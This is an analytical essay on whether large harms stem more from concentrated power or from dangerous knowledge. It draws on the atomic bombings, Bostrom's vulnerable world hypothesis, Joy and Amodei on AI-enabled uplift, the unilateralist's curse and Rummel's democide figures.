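# Do large harms come more from disproportionate power or from disproportionate knowledge?

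## The question, its terms and the two accounts

The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 depended on physicists and engineers who knew how to build them, and on governments that paid for the work and ordered the attacks. The historian of science Alex Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, noted that published estimates of the dead differ by a factor of about two. An extract from his longer article on the history site Bunk gives a low estimate of 110,000 for the two cities together, from the 1940s, and a high one of about 210,000, from a 1977 re-estimate.

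Do those deaths stem more from the people who had the know-how or from the people who had the money and authority? The same question arises for other technologies and institutions, and lately for advanced AI, where it bears on whether overseers should worry more about who controls the systems or about what users learn from them. The power account is that large harms come mainly from actors with too much unchecked power. The knowledge account is that they come mainly from dangerous know-how, or from facts that some people have and others lack.

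The atomic bomb is a useful test because building it took a great deal of both power and knowledge. The US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* puts the wartime project's workforce at 130,000 at its peak and its spending at $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 prices. The project built towns for its workers and their families. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons, had about 6,000 residents by 1945, and Oak Ridge, which produced enriched uranium, had about 75,000. Because these figures include families, they are only a rough guide to the number of workers, but designing the bomb seems to have occupied far fewer people than making the material for it.

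### Terms

Power means the ability to make things happen through command of people, money, weapons, infrastructure or law. Know-how means the knowledge and skill needed to carry out a task, written down or not. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put on paper. A recipe gives the quantities, but a baker learns to feel when the dough is ready by making bread. Tacit knowledge affects how dangerous a stolen document is, because the thief may still lack the practice needed to use it.

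Private information, by contrast, consists of facts that one party has and the people affected lack. A factory owner who knows that the local well is poisoned, when the people who drink from it don't, needs no special skill to do harm with that information.

The person in charge does not always have the private information. President Truman had authority over the atomic bombings, but his subordinates may have known more about the targets than he did. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein argues that Truman more likely than not believed Hiroshima was a military base. On this account, Truman's one real decision before the attack was to back his Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, in sparing Kyoto, and he misunderstood this as a choice between a city and a base. He learned the truth on 8 August, two days after the attack, and had no warning of the Nagasaki raid, which was already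 under way. The day after Nagasaki, he ordered the bombings to stop. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, described the president's role as "one of noninterference". In an American Institute of Physics interview, *Q&A* (2026), Wellerstein adds that Stimson and General George Marshall approved the strike order, and that he has found no contemporary evidence that Truman even saw it. Wellerstein infers this account from Truman's journal and gaps in the files, and presents it as an interpretation.

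A large share of power or knowledge is not in itself a fault. A surgeon knows far more than her patient, but she answers to a licensing board and has years of training in when not to operate. Power or knowledge is "disproportionate" here when it is far greater than other people's share and neither accountability nor good judgement has kept up with it. An actor can do well on one of these three comparisons and badly on another. Truman, for instance, answered to voters, but they could hardly hold him to account for the Manhattan Project, which they had never heard of.

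In this report, a large harm is an event or policy that kills at least thousands of people or does comparable lasting damage. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous ability to more people or groups, while concentration of power is the shift of decisive control to fewer people or groups. Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task. If a novice would succeed one time in ten without the tool and three times in ten with it, the uplift is twenty percentage points.

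### Three readings of "stem more from"

People who say that harm stems more from power than from knowledge, or the reverse, may mean any of three things: that one factor accounts for the larger share of past harm, that reducing it now would prevent the most harm, or that it is the most likely source of the worst future harm. The factor that fits one of these meanings may not fit another, as is the case with the nuclear bomb.

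Counting past harm by perpetrator attributes all the deaths from nuclear attacks to power, because a government carried out both atomic attacks and nobody outside a state has ever set off a nuclear weapon. But there would have been no bomb if either the physicists or the government had been missing. If responsibility means that the harm would not have happened otherwise, each group is responsible for all of it, and the shares add up to 200 per cent. Counting by perpetrator avoids this by assigning the deaths to whoever gave the order. That is a reasonable convention, but it favours the power account before any deaths are counted.

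The answer is different for prevention. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), an essay on artificial superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at virtually every mental task), the physicist Michael Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapon designer, thought a simple home-made nuclear bomb quite plausible. Taylor's published remarks prompted at least two people to produce plausible designs. So far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, is still so hard to get. Governments can't make the world forget the physics, but they can guard the material. That means keeping control of it in few hands, whereas someone who had looked only at the death toll might have recommended spreading control more widely.

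The people who command existing arsenals need to be restrained, but here too the history doesn't fit a simple distrust of concentrated power. After the war, Truman largely denied the military access to nuclear weapons and kept the decision to use them for himself. Wellerstein considers the attitude behind this policy a major reason nobody has used one in war since.

On the worst future harm, Nielsen thinks that a world with fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps avoid nuclear war, but that a world with thousands of rogue nuclear actors could not. If bomb material ever became easy to obtain, the main danger would be know-how. But he grants that home-made bombs would not threaten humanity on their own. In the catastrophe he describes, a small attack sets off a major exchange, which requires the arsenals of states. So the answer depends on whether the material stays scarce, though even if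 it does not, most of the destruction would still come from the power of states.

### The two accounts at their strongest

The best reason for the power account is that large-scale killing usually takes many people, and only someone who commands people and money can organize them and keep them working while others object. The political scientist R. J. Rummel went further and argued that the less accountable a government is, the more people it kills. A powerful actor can also buy the knowledge it lacks, as the American government did to build the atomic bomb. It is much harder for someone with knowledge to acquire power. A physicist who knew exactly how the bomb worked could not have paid for the uranium plants at Oak Ridge.

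The case for worrying about dangerous know-how rests on how many people could have it. A handful of governments can watch and deter one another. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that skill alone would become enough to cause a catastrophe. If it did, everyone with the skill would have to refrain from causing one, indefinitely. Nielsen uses fire to counter the common feeling that cheap mass destruction must be impossible because large effects normally need large causes. One person can start a fire for nothing, and in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost some $55 billion to fire. The example shows that a tiny input can do great damage, but not that anything worse remains to be discovered. Nielsen says that we know of no cheap and easy technology that could end humanity. He suspects that one exists, while an acquaintance he respects thinks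 it extremely unlikely, and he concedes that neither of them can prove it.

The knowledge account also covers private information, which is dangerous for a different reason than know-how. People cannot avoid, resist or vote on a danger they have not heard of, and those who know about it can act before others find out. Secrecy makes this problem worse, but it helps against dangerous know-how, which does harm by spreading. The Manhattan Project's secrecy had both effects. It was meant to keep the design from other states, but it also kept Americans from debating whether to build the bomb. Most of them were astounded to learn that the project existed, according to the Department of Energy. Because the remedies are nearly opposite, anyone who says that "knowledge" causes harm should specify which kind.

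### Haldane, Russell and Sagan

The disagreement predates the atomic bomb. In February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to a Cambridge discussion club, later published as *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* (Haldane, 1924), which put discoverers at the centre of events. He began with a battle he had seen in 1915, in which the masses of smoke looked like the protagonists and the few visible men like their servants. He named scientists and inventors, among them the chemist Kekulé, rather than idealists as the people who had reduced war to an absurdity. He took seriously the objection that man armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches, but replied that applied science magnifies injustices until people can no longer bear them and put a stop to them. He thought the prospect was hopeful only if mankind could adjust its morality to its powers.

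The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, argued that science would mostly serve "dominant groups". Telegraphs and railways let a central authority give orders and send troops to enforce them, and modern printing and schooling let it shape opinion. A considerable share of scientists already worked on attack and defence. On this view, science helps the holders of power do more of what they already want, and Russell judged their purposes mainly bad. He did not expect expertise to improve those purposes. He wrote that physiologists who learned to make people kind by injection would sooner win titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits.

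Charles Rubin, in The New Atlantis' *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* (2005), thinks the real disagreement between Haldane and Russell is about moral progress. Haldane expected morality to adapt to new powers, while Russell doubted that people could muster enough kindliness to use those powers well. Rubin mentions only in passing their disagreement over whether scientists are masters or servants, which bears more directly on power and knowledge. Haldane called capital and labour the scientist's masters but thought that discoverers were more deeply in control, because they change what people can do and believe. Russell saw scientists as servants of the rulers. Rubin also finds a weakness in Russell's argument. Russell said at the start that he would almost entirely ignore how science changes people's outlook and discuss only how it helps them satisfy desires they already have. He was therefore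 more or less bound to find science serving the old dominant groups, because he had set aside the chance that it might create new ones.

Russell's remedy is odd for someone who blamed the powerful. He saw solid hope only in one group, "say the United States", dominating the world and in time becoming an orderly world government, though he then wondered whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

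He also wrote that "the heart is as necessary for a good life as the head", an idea that departs from both accounts. The astronomer Carl Sagan made it his main theme seventy years later. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he granted that science and technology had created many of our dangers, but thought the deeper cause was that we had grown powerful "without becoming commensurately wise". In *Billions and Billions* (1997), he asked whether it would be wise to give a handgun to an infant in a crib, an image similar to Haldane's baby but with a more dangerous object.

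Sagan's view differs from the power account, although he uses the word "powerful", because his "we" is the whole species. The power and knowledge accounts are both about inequality, because some people can do, or know, much more than others. Sagan's complaint could be true even if everyone had the same power and knowledge, provided that everyone was also foolish. Poor judgement is part of what "disproportionate" means here, so the positions overlap, but they differ on what to change. Someone who holds the power account wants to reduce power or make it answerable, and someone who holds the knowledge account wants to restrict know-how or publish what is hidden. Sagan wanted people and their institutions to grow up, which might leave both power and knowledge unchanged.

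### How each factor produces the other

Power and knowledge are hard to compare as sources of harm because each can help an actor gain the other. States and firms use their power to hire experts. Haldane expected capitalism to go on protecting the scientific worker as one of the geese that lay its golden eggs, and thought competing nations were unlikely to give up the advantages of research. Knowledge can also bring power. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, came to lead the wartime agency that directed American military research. Groves and Stimson could decide so much about the bombings partly because they understood the plans and Truman did not. The most powerful actors therefore tend to be among the best informed, so we cannot determine which advantage caused the harm just by counting who did the most damage.

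*When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), an essay by John Wentworth on the forum LessWrong, argues that past a certain point more power achieves little, because knowledge has become the scarce ingredient. An American president can order people about but cannot order a virus to stop replicating. Some set of orders would probably end an epidemic, but the president does not know which. Hiring experts is of limited help, because the president cannot tell the few people who do know from the many who wrongly think they do. Wentworth compares power to the nitrogen in a reactor that makes ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen. If the reactor has only a few grams of hydrogen, it will yield only a few grams of ammonia, however many tons of nitrogen go in. Louis XV of France, for example, died of smallpox in 1774, the same year that a dairy farmer protected his own family with cowpox.

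One reader objected that a president or a billionaire can back many laboratories at once and wait for one to succeed. Wentworth had already dismissed this as "spray and pray", a poor method when there are so many possible answers. The Manhattan Project suggests he dismissed it too quickly. In 1940 the American government did not know how to make an atomic bomb, and it bought the knowledge within five years. Wentworth's point about telling experts apart holds up better. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's senior military adviser, had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. Nielsen recalls that Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured Truman that the bomb would never go off.

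If Wentworth's picture is roughly right, it can be put in a line. Let P be the greatest harm that an actor's power would allow if know-how were no obstacle, and K the greatest harm that its know-how would allow if power were no obstacle. The harm within its reach is then

harm = min(P, K)

and cutting the larger of the two changes nothing until it drops below the smaller. For the American government in 1940, K was the smaller: it had the money and lacked the design. For a private group with a plausible design and no fissile material, P is the smaller. The limiting factor depends on the actor, which is one reason why people arguing from different examples so often talk past each other.

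Wentworth, however, was writing about cures, economic growth and peace, which are hard to bring about, while destruction is often easy. A ruler cannot order a virus to stop but can order soldiers to seize a province's grain, and starving the province this way takes no rare knowledge. For harms of that kind, K is high for almost everybody, and the ruler differs from everybody else in P.

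## Models of a few strong actors and many weak ones

Under the rule harm = min(P, K), surplus power or surplus know-how is useless. But actors can often make up for a shortage of one with plenty of the other. A rich government with mediocre engineers can try ten designs at once, and a gifted engineer can sometimes manage with cheap equipment. A product allows for this:

harm = power × know-how

If either power or know-how is zero, there is no harm, and more of either makes the harm worse. Nobody has measured power or know-how on such a scale, so the formula is only an aid to thinking. It is mainly useful for showing what goes wrong when people try to say what share of a harm came from each factor.

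Suppose the harm a regime can do equals its power multiplied by its know-how. It starts with one unit of each and later has four units of power and three of know-how, so the harm it can do rises from one unit to twelve. How much of that increase comes from power depends on which the regime gained first, even though it ends up equally dangerous either way. If it gained power first, harm rose from one to four and then, with the know-how, to twelve, so power accounts for three of the eleven extra units and know-how for eight. If it gained know-how first, harm rose from one to three and then to twelve, so power accounts for nine and know-how for two. Averaging the two orders gives six for power and five for know-how. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is a fair way to split a bill, but it doesn't tell us what caused the harm.

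The formula, which multiplies know-how by power, is more useful for deciding which factor to cut. An actor with ten units of know-how and two of power can do twenty units of harm. Removing one unit of know-how leaves eighteen, while removing one unit of power leaves ten, so a one-unit cut to the scarcer factor prevents more harm. But a unit of power and a unit of know-how are not comparable amounts. A 10 per cent cut in either factor reduces harm by 10 per cent, so the practical question is which factor is easier to cut by that proportion.

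### Adding up over many actors

The product describes one actor, but the two accounts also disagree about how many actors to worry about. A simple way to compare a few strong actors with many weak ones is to estimate the deaths that each group would cause in an average year:

expected deaths per year = N × p × D

N is the number of actors able to cause a disaster, p is the chance that a given actor causes one in a given year, and D is the number of deaths per disaster. Power mostly raises D, the spread of know-how raises N, and motive determines p. All the figures in this table are invented.

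| Who can act | N | p per year | D | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong actors | 10 | 0.5% | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Experts | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| The public, once the ability spreads | 100 million | 1 in a million | 100,000 | 10 million |
| The public, if fewer want to attack | 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |

When only experts have the ability, the strong actors cause 500 times as many expected deaths as the experts do. If 100 million people gain it, the weak actors cause 20 times as many as the strong actors. Each person with the ability adds a tenth of an expected death per year, so the two groups cause the same number of deaths when five million people have it.

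This ranking is sensitive to both values of p. Lowering the public's p from one in a million to one in 100 million raises the break-even point to 500 million people and ranks the strong actors first again. Lowering the strong actors' p from 0.5% to 0.05% reduces the break-even point to 500,000 people. I know of no evidence that would let us estimate either value to within a factor of ten.

The historical record is also less informative about strong actors than about weak ones. If ten strong actors each had a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster in any given year, about 95 years in 100 would pass without one, and the chance of twenty quiet years in a row would be 37%. A generation could live through those years and conclude that the danger was imaginary, even though the long-run average was half a million deaths a year. A hundred million weak actors, each with a one-in-a-million chance of attacking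 in a given year, would carry out about a hundred attacks a year, so everybody would be aware of the danger.

People would then defend themselves, and if defences prevent a share b of the deaths, the formula becomes N × p × D × (1 − b). In the example, defences would have to prevent 95 per cent of the deaths from weak actors to reduce them to the number caused by strong actors. If they prevented 99 per cent, weak actors would cause only 100,000 deaths a year. Police and checks on suppliers can stop an amateur, but they are of little use against a government that commands the police and owns the laboratories.

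### Joy's argument and the reply

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) feared that the ability to cause large harms would spread from a few experts to the public. He observed that nuclear weapons had required closely protected information and raw materials that were effectively unavailable, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activities. He expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

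The first claim is that N will rise. The second is that D will stop depending on what the attacker owns, because organisms and some future machines, unlike bombs, can copy themselves. I think the second claim matters more, because without replication a person with no money and no followers could usually do little damage, however much he knew.

Joy also considers concentrated power. Early in the essay he quotes a passage in which a tiny elite controls the machines and no longer needs the masses. He admits to seeing some merit in its reasoning, although Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wrote it. But the danger Joy describes as new is the empowerment of "extreme individuals".

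Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accused Joy of tunnel vision for projecting a technology's path as if nobody would react to it. They recalled a physicist who in 1940 promised uranium power in every home, and experts who in 1974 forecast some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when the actual number was around 100. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable until protesters, regulators and shoppers obstructed it. They added that replicators depend on their surroundings, which people can change, as they did with sanitary codes. They also warned that exaggerating threats does harm too, as when Malthus's forecast that population would outrun food provided a rationale for the repressive Poor Laws of nineteenth-century England.

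In terms of the formula, Brown and Duguid are saying that Joy left out b. This is fair, but their best example concerns companies, which need customers and licences, and someone who wants to kill many people needs neither. They also mainly disputed that these technologies would annihilate society, and accepted that people might do savage things with them. Their reply is therefore compatible with harms that kill thousands or even millions.

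Neither side has a good forecasting record. Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by 2020. Brown and Duguid thought computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, but AI systems have long since surpassed that level.

In "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2018), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who wrote in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people now than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. Sandberg found that an AK-47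 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need big support teams.

A flat record of damage is evidence against a gradual rise, but weaker evidence against Joy, who predicted a threshold. If attackers lack one essential ingredient, the damage they do stays flat until the ingredient becomes easy to get, and then it jumps. However, a theory that fits a flat record and a rising one equally well is hard to refute, so people who hold it need to give some other reason to believe it.

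### Ability and motive

The table gives experts and the public the same p, but Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks their values differ. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and suggests that these may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such people seldom want to commit mass murder, and the disturbed loners who do usually lack the skill and discipline. Amodei worries that AI will break this correlation by giving the loner a virologist's abilities.

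Another example with invented numbers shows how much the correlation matters. Suppose that in a given year one expert in 100 million would attack, against one in a million of the general public. Ten thousand experts would carry out an average of one attack every 10,000 years. If 100 million members of the public gained the same ability, they would carry out about 100 attacks a year. N would grow ten-thousandfold, but the number of attacks would grow a millionfold, because the newcomers are a hundred times more likely to attack. If Amodei is right, we can infer little from the good behaviour of today's virologists about what everybody else would do with their skills.

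The pattern has exceptions, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters of 2001, but Amodei argues that they attract so much attention because they are rare. He also considers evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict him. He answers that if an attack takes great skill, those who succeed must be skilled, even if most people with the motive are not. This works for difficult attacks but would not explain a surplus of educated people among terrorists whose attacks took little skill, so the correlation remains a plausible assumption that needs testing.

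Amodei himself thinks the best objection is that people who could carry out a biological attack with an AI's help may not want to. They might infect themselves, they could not easily choose their victims, and the method doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The work might take months, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. Amodei adds that styles of murder come and go like fads. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shooters became more common later, with no change in technology to explain the shift.

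He replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers are willing to spend a long time preparing, and a very rare motive has to arise only once. He would bet against an attack happening immediately after the ability becomes widespread, but sees a serious risk when millions of people have it for a few years.

I find the objection stronger than Amodei does in one respect. Patience and discipline are part of what makes the virologist unusual, and a tool that supplies knowledge doesn't necessarily supply them, so it may only partly break the correlation. But the point about fads supports Amodei's argument, because it suggests that p is not constant. If one attack inspired imitators, p could rise for many people at once, and an average over quiet years would badly understate the danger.

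Amodei also doubts that defence will help much in biology. A pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly on a large scale. In the formula, b would be low for the kind of attack with the highest D.

Amodei, who worries more about the seizure of power than about terrorism, points out that seizing power depends on whether a single actor can become stronger than everybody else. Many weak groups do not add up to such an actor, so to assess this danger one should look at the strongest actor. For destruction that is easier to cause than to prevent, one should instead count all the actors who could cause it.

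### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a more general framework that covers both kinds of actor. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and we cannot put a ball back.

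Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. Some actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

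Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type 1, destruction becomes too easy. He imagines that in the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would have wanted to keep the method secret, but to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. This is the purest case of the knowledge account, because people already have the materials and lack only the method.

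Ease and destructiveness trade off against each other in Type 1, much as N and D do in the formula. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably not last more than a few years if the same team could use that year to make a pathogen that killed billions.

Halving p in the formula halves the expected deaths, but Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual in his scenario would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The effect is small because we do not know how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe. If an average person could kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, with each power of ten about equally likely, the range spans about four powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers is a shift of only 0.3 of a power of ten, or about 7.5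 per cent of that range. In most cases, either half the attackers would still be enough or the full number would have been too few.

Type 2a, in which a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it, fits the power account. During the Cold War each superpower could hide missiles in submarines, so neither could expect to destroy the other's arsenal in a surprise attack. Bostrom asks us to imagine that submarines had been easy to track. Each side would then have had reason to strike first, for fear that the other would. Neither would have needed unusual motives or secret skills. In the invented example, an incentive that raised the strong actors' p from 0.5% to 10% would raise their expected toll to 10 million deaths a year, the same toll as giving the ability to 100 million people.

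Type 2b fits neither account well. In it, many people each do something slightly damaging because it benefits them, and the combined damage is catastrophic. Bostrom's example is a version of global warming in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. N is in the billions, p is close to one and D is tiny. No driver has disproportionate power, and the problem would persist even if every driver understood it. Bostrom suspects that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of income might tempt half the world's population to take part.

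Type 0 is an accident that nobody foresees. In 1954 American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would contribute nothing. The fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The cause was too little knowledge, which neither account covers. Bostrom notes that Manhattan Project scientists had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. He thinks that if they had found a 1 per cent chance that it would, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear of a German bomb, and he would class that case as Type 2a. It would also have involved private information, since a few officials would have been risking the lives of people who did not know about the danger.

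*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) contrasts that hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which civilisation is extremely unlikely to discover black-ball technologies, even without stronger policing. Nielsen gives two reasons against complacency. One is that the energy in a nuclear explosion is surprisingly cheap. A kilotonne's worth would cost about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, so the enormous expense of the first bombs did not come from the energy itself.

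The other is a reply to the argument that if an easy catastrophe were possible, it would already have happened by chance. Natural processes try combinations at random, whereas a person who understands chemistry can go straight to the dangerous one. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium dust. Its inhabitants would hardly know fire, because carbon dioxide normally smothers it. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they learned enough chemistry, any one of them could set the planet alight. He has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example shows only that a civilisation could be vulnerable without suspecting it, not how probable this is on Earth.

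### When the remedy is the other danger

Bostrom concludes that only two measures would protect against vulnerabilities in general: policing good enough to stop almost any individual, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. His example of such policing is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output.

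The obvious objection is that this gives enormous power to whoever runs the system. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, that a captured world government might permanently end political progress, and that building such a system even as a precaution risks "turnkey totalitarianism". He also grants that better domestic control could make Type 2a worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Hanson objects that Bostrom, treating these drawbacks as already well known, says almost nothing about them when he weighs the case for more governance. Nielsen describes the result as a world that survives, but in which "you now live under Big Brother".

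The invented figures give a rough idea of when the surveillance would be worthwhile. Suppose it prevents 90 per cent of the deaths caused by weak actors but creates one more strong actor like the ten in the table, adding 50,000 expected deaths a year. It would then prevent only 900 deaths a year if 10,000 experts can attack, but nine million if 100 million people can. The break-even point is about 560,000 people able to attack. Counting the loss of freedom would raise that number, perhaps a great deal.

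Bostrom argues against waiting until the ability has spread to build the system, because the warning might come only days or hours ahead and the system would take years to build. He suggests having it ready but mostly unused, and designing it so that several independent parties must agree before anyone can operate it. Nielsen asks whether engineers and lawmakers could design surveillance with very strong guarantees of liberty. He is somewhat encouraged that few existing systems have had much outside oversight, since this leaves a lot of room for improvement. But he is uneasy that technical solutions tend to transfer power to the people who build the technology.

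Surveillance might even increase the number of attackers. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual as fixed, although totalitarianism helps to create it. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is poor evidence for the size of an effect, but we can work out how large it would have to be to cancel the benefit of surveillance. If surveillance stops 90 per cent of attacks, oppression would have to multiply attempts by ten. If it stops only half, doubling them would be enough. The objection is therefore strongest against surveillance that is oppressive and not very effective.

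### The unilateralist's curse

The attackers discussed so far all meant to do harm or accepted it in pursuit of another goal. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that a group of well-meaning people can also be dangerous if any one of them can act alone.

Suppose that n people can each publish a dangerous discovery. Publication would in fact do more harm than good, and each person wants to publish only if it would do good. Let p now stand for the chance that any one of them wrongly concludes that it would. Each person gets it right with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, they all get it right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one publishes is

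1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent, this probability is 4.9 per cent for five people and 63 per cent for a hundred. Nobody in the group is malicious, selfish or even unusually careless. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that person is likely to be.

The chance p that any one person acts depends on how bad the idea is. Bostrom and colleagues model each person's judgement as the true value of the action plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action worthwhile, and with four people the chance that at least one acts is about one half. This assumes that the errors are independent. People who read the same books and talk to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may behave more like ten.

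Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 to hunt and to remind him of home. Many others could have done the same, and one person was enough to give the country one of its worst pests. In the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive* magazine then pieced together the mechanism and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about the weapons. Publishing the mechanism was less clearly a mistake than releasing the rabbits.

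Most of these examples involve people with knowledge, but the curse applies to powerful actors too. If twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the atmosphere, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to, the chance that at least one would do so is 18 per cent. Where every member of a group has a veto, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council do, a single mistaken pessimist can block something good. Spreading power among more people may therefore prevent good actions if each person has a veto, or permit bad ones if each can act alone.

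To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their reasoning, take a vote, or demand stronger evidence. In one version of the model, where the value of the action is uncertain, someone deciding alone could act on any estimate above zero, but two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1.

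But conformity would also have silenced some people we are glad to have heard from. Bostrom and his coauthors give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and his coauthors suggest that a fairer vote might have included people outside the government, and that we may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, rejects even the name and observes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

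Whether the curse is bad depends a good deal on whether the secret is know-how or private information. If a hundred people each have a 1 per cent chance of revealing a secret, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will. That is alarming if the secret is how to make a weapon, but if they are officials who know that their government is hiding a danger, it is one of the public's better protections.

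## Counts of deaths by states and by small groups

Real figures can replace invented ones, at least for killings by governments. In 1986, R. J. Rummel, the political scientist who argued that less accountable governments kill more people, began counting everyone governments had murdered since 1900. Counts of deaths from terrorism cover only the years since 1970 and come mainly from news reports.

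### Rummel's count

In *Power Kills*, Rummel uses "democide" to mean a government's intentional killing of an unarmed person who poses no physical threat. The term also covers deaths that a government might as well have intended, such as those of prisoners it starves and overworks. It includes genocide, purges of political opponents and the indiscriminate bombing of cities, but excludes deaths in combat, executions for murder and the deaths of civilians caught in an attack on a military target. Rummel included the dead of Hiroshima and Nagasaki because he counted any wartime killing that the Geneva Conventions now forbid.

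Rummel worked from almost 8,200 estimates, collected from more than a thousand sources. For each government he added up the lowest estimate for every event, then the highest, and chose a figure in between based on the sources he thought most objective. His middle total for 1900 to 1987 was 169 million dead, and his high total was about 360 million. He said that his figures look more exact than they are, and noted that even the best estimates of the Holocaust differed by more than 40 per cent.

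Four governments account for about three-quarters of the total: the Soviet Union (62 million), communist China (35 million), Nazi Germany (21 million) and Nationalist China (10 million). The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1978, killed fewer people but a larger share of their subjects, over 31 per cent. By comparison, about 38.5 million people died in battle in all the century's wars up to 1987.

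In 2005 Rummel raised his total for democide, or murder by government, from 174 million to 262 million for 1900 to 1999, according to his web page *20th Century Democide*. He made two changes, a few weeks apart. First, he counted 38 million deaths in China's famine of 1958 to 1962 as murder, having previously counted none. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Democide* (2005) quotes him explaining that Jung Chang's *Wild Swans* and the biography of Mao she wrote with Jon Halliday had changed his mind about China. Then, after studying King Leopold's rule in the Congo, Rummel (2005) added 50 million deaths in the colonies, where he had previously counted 870,000. The Chinese revision mostly reflects a new judgment that Mao's government had murdered these people, not a new estimate of how many had died.

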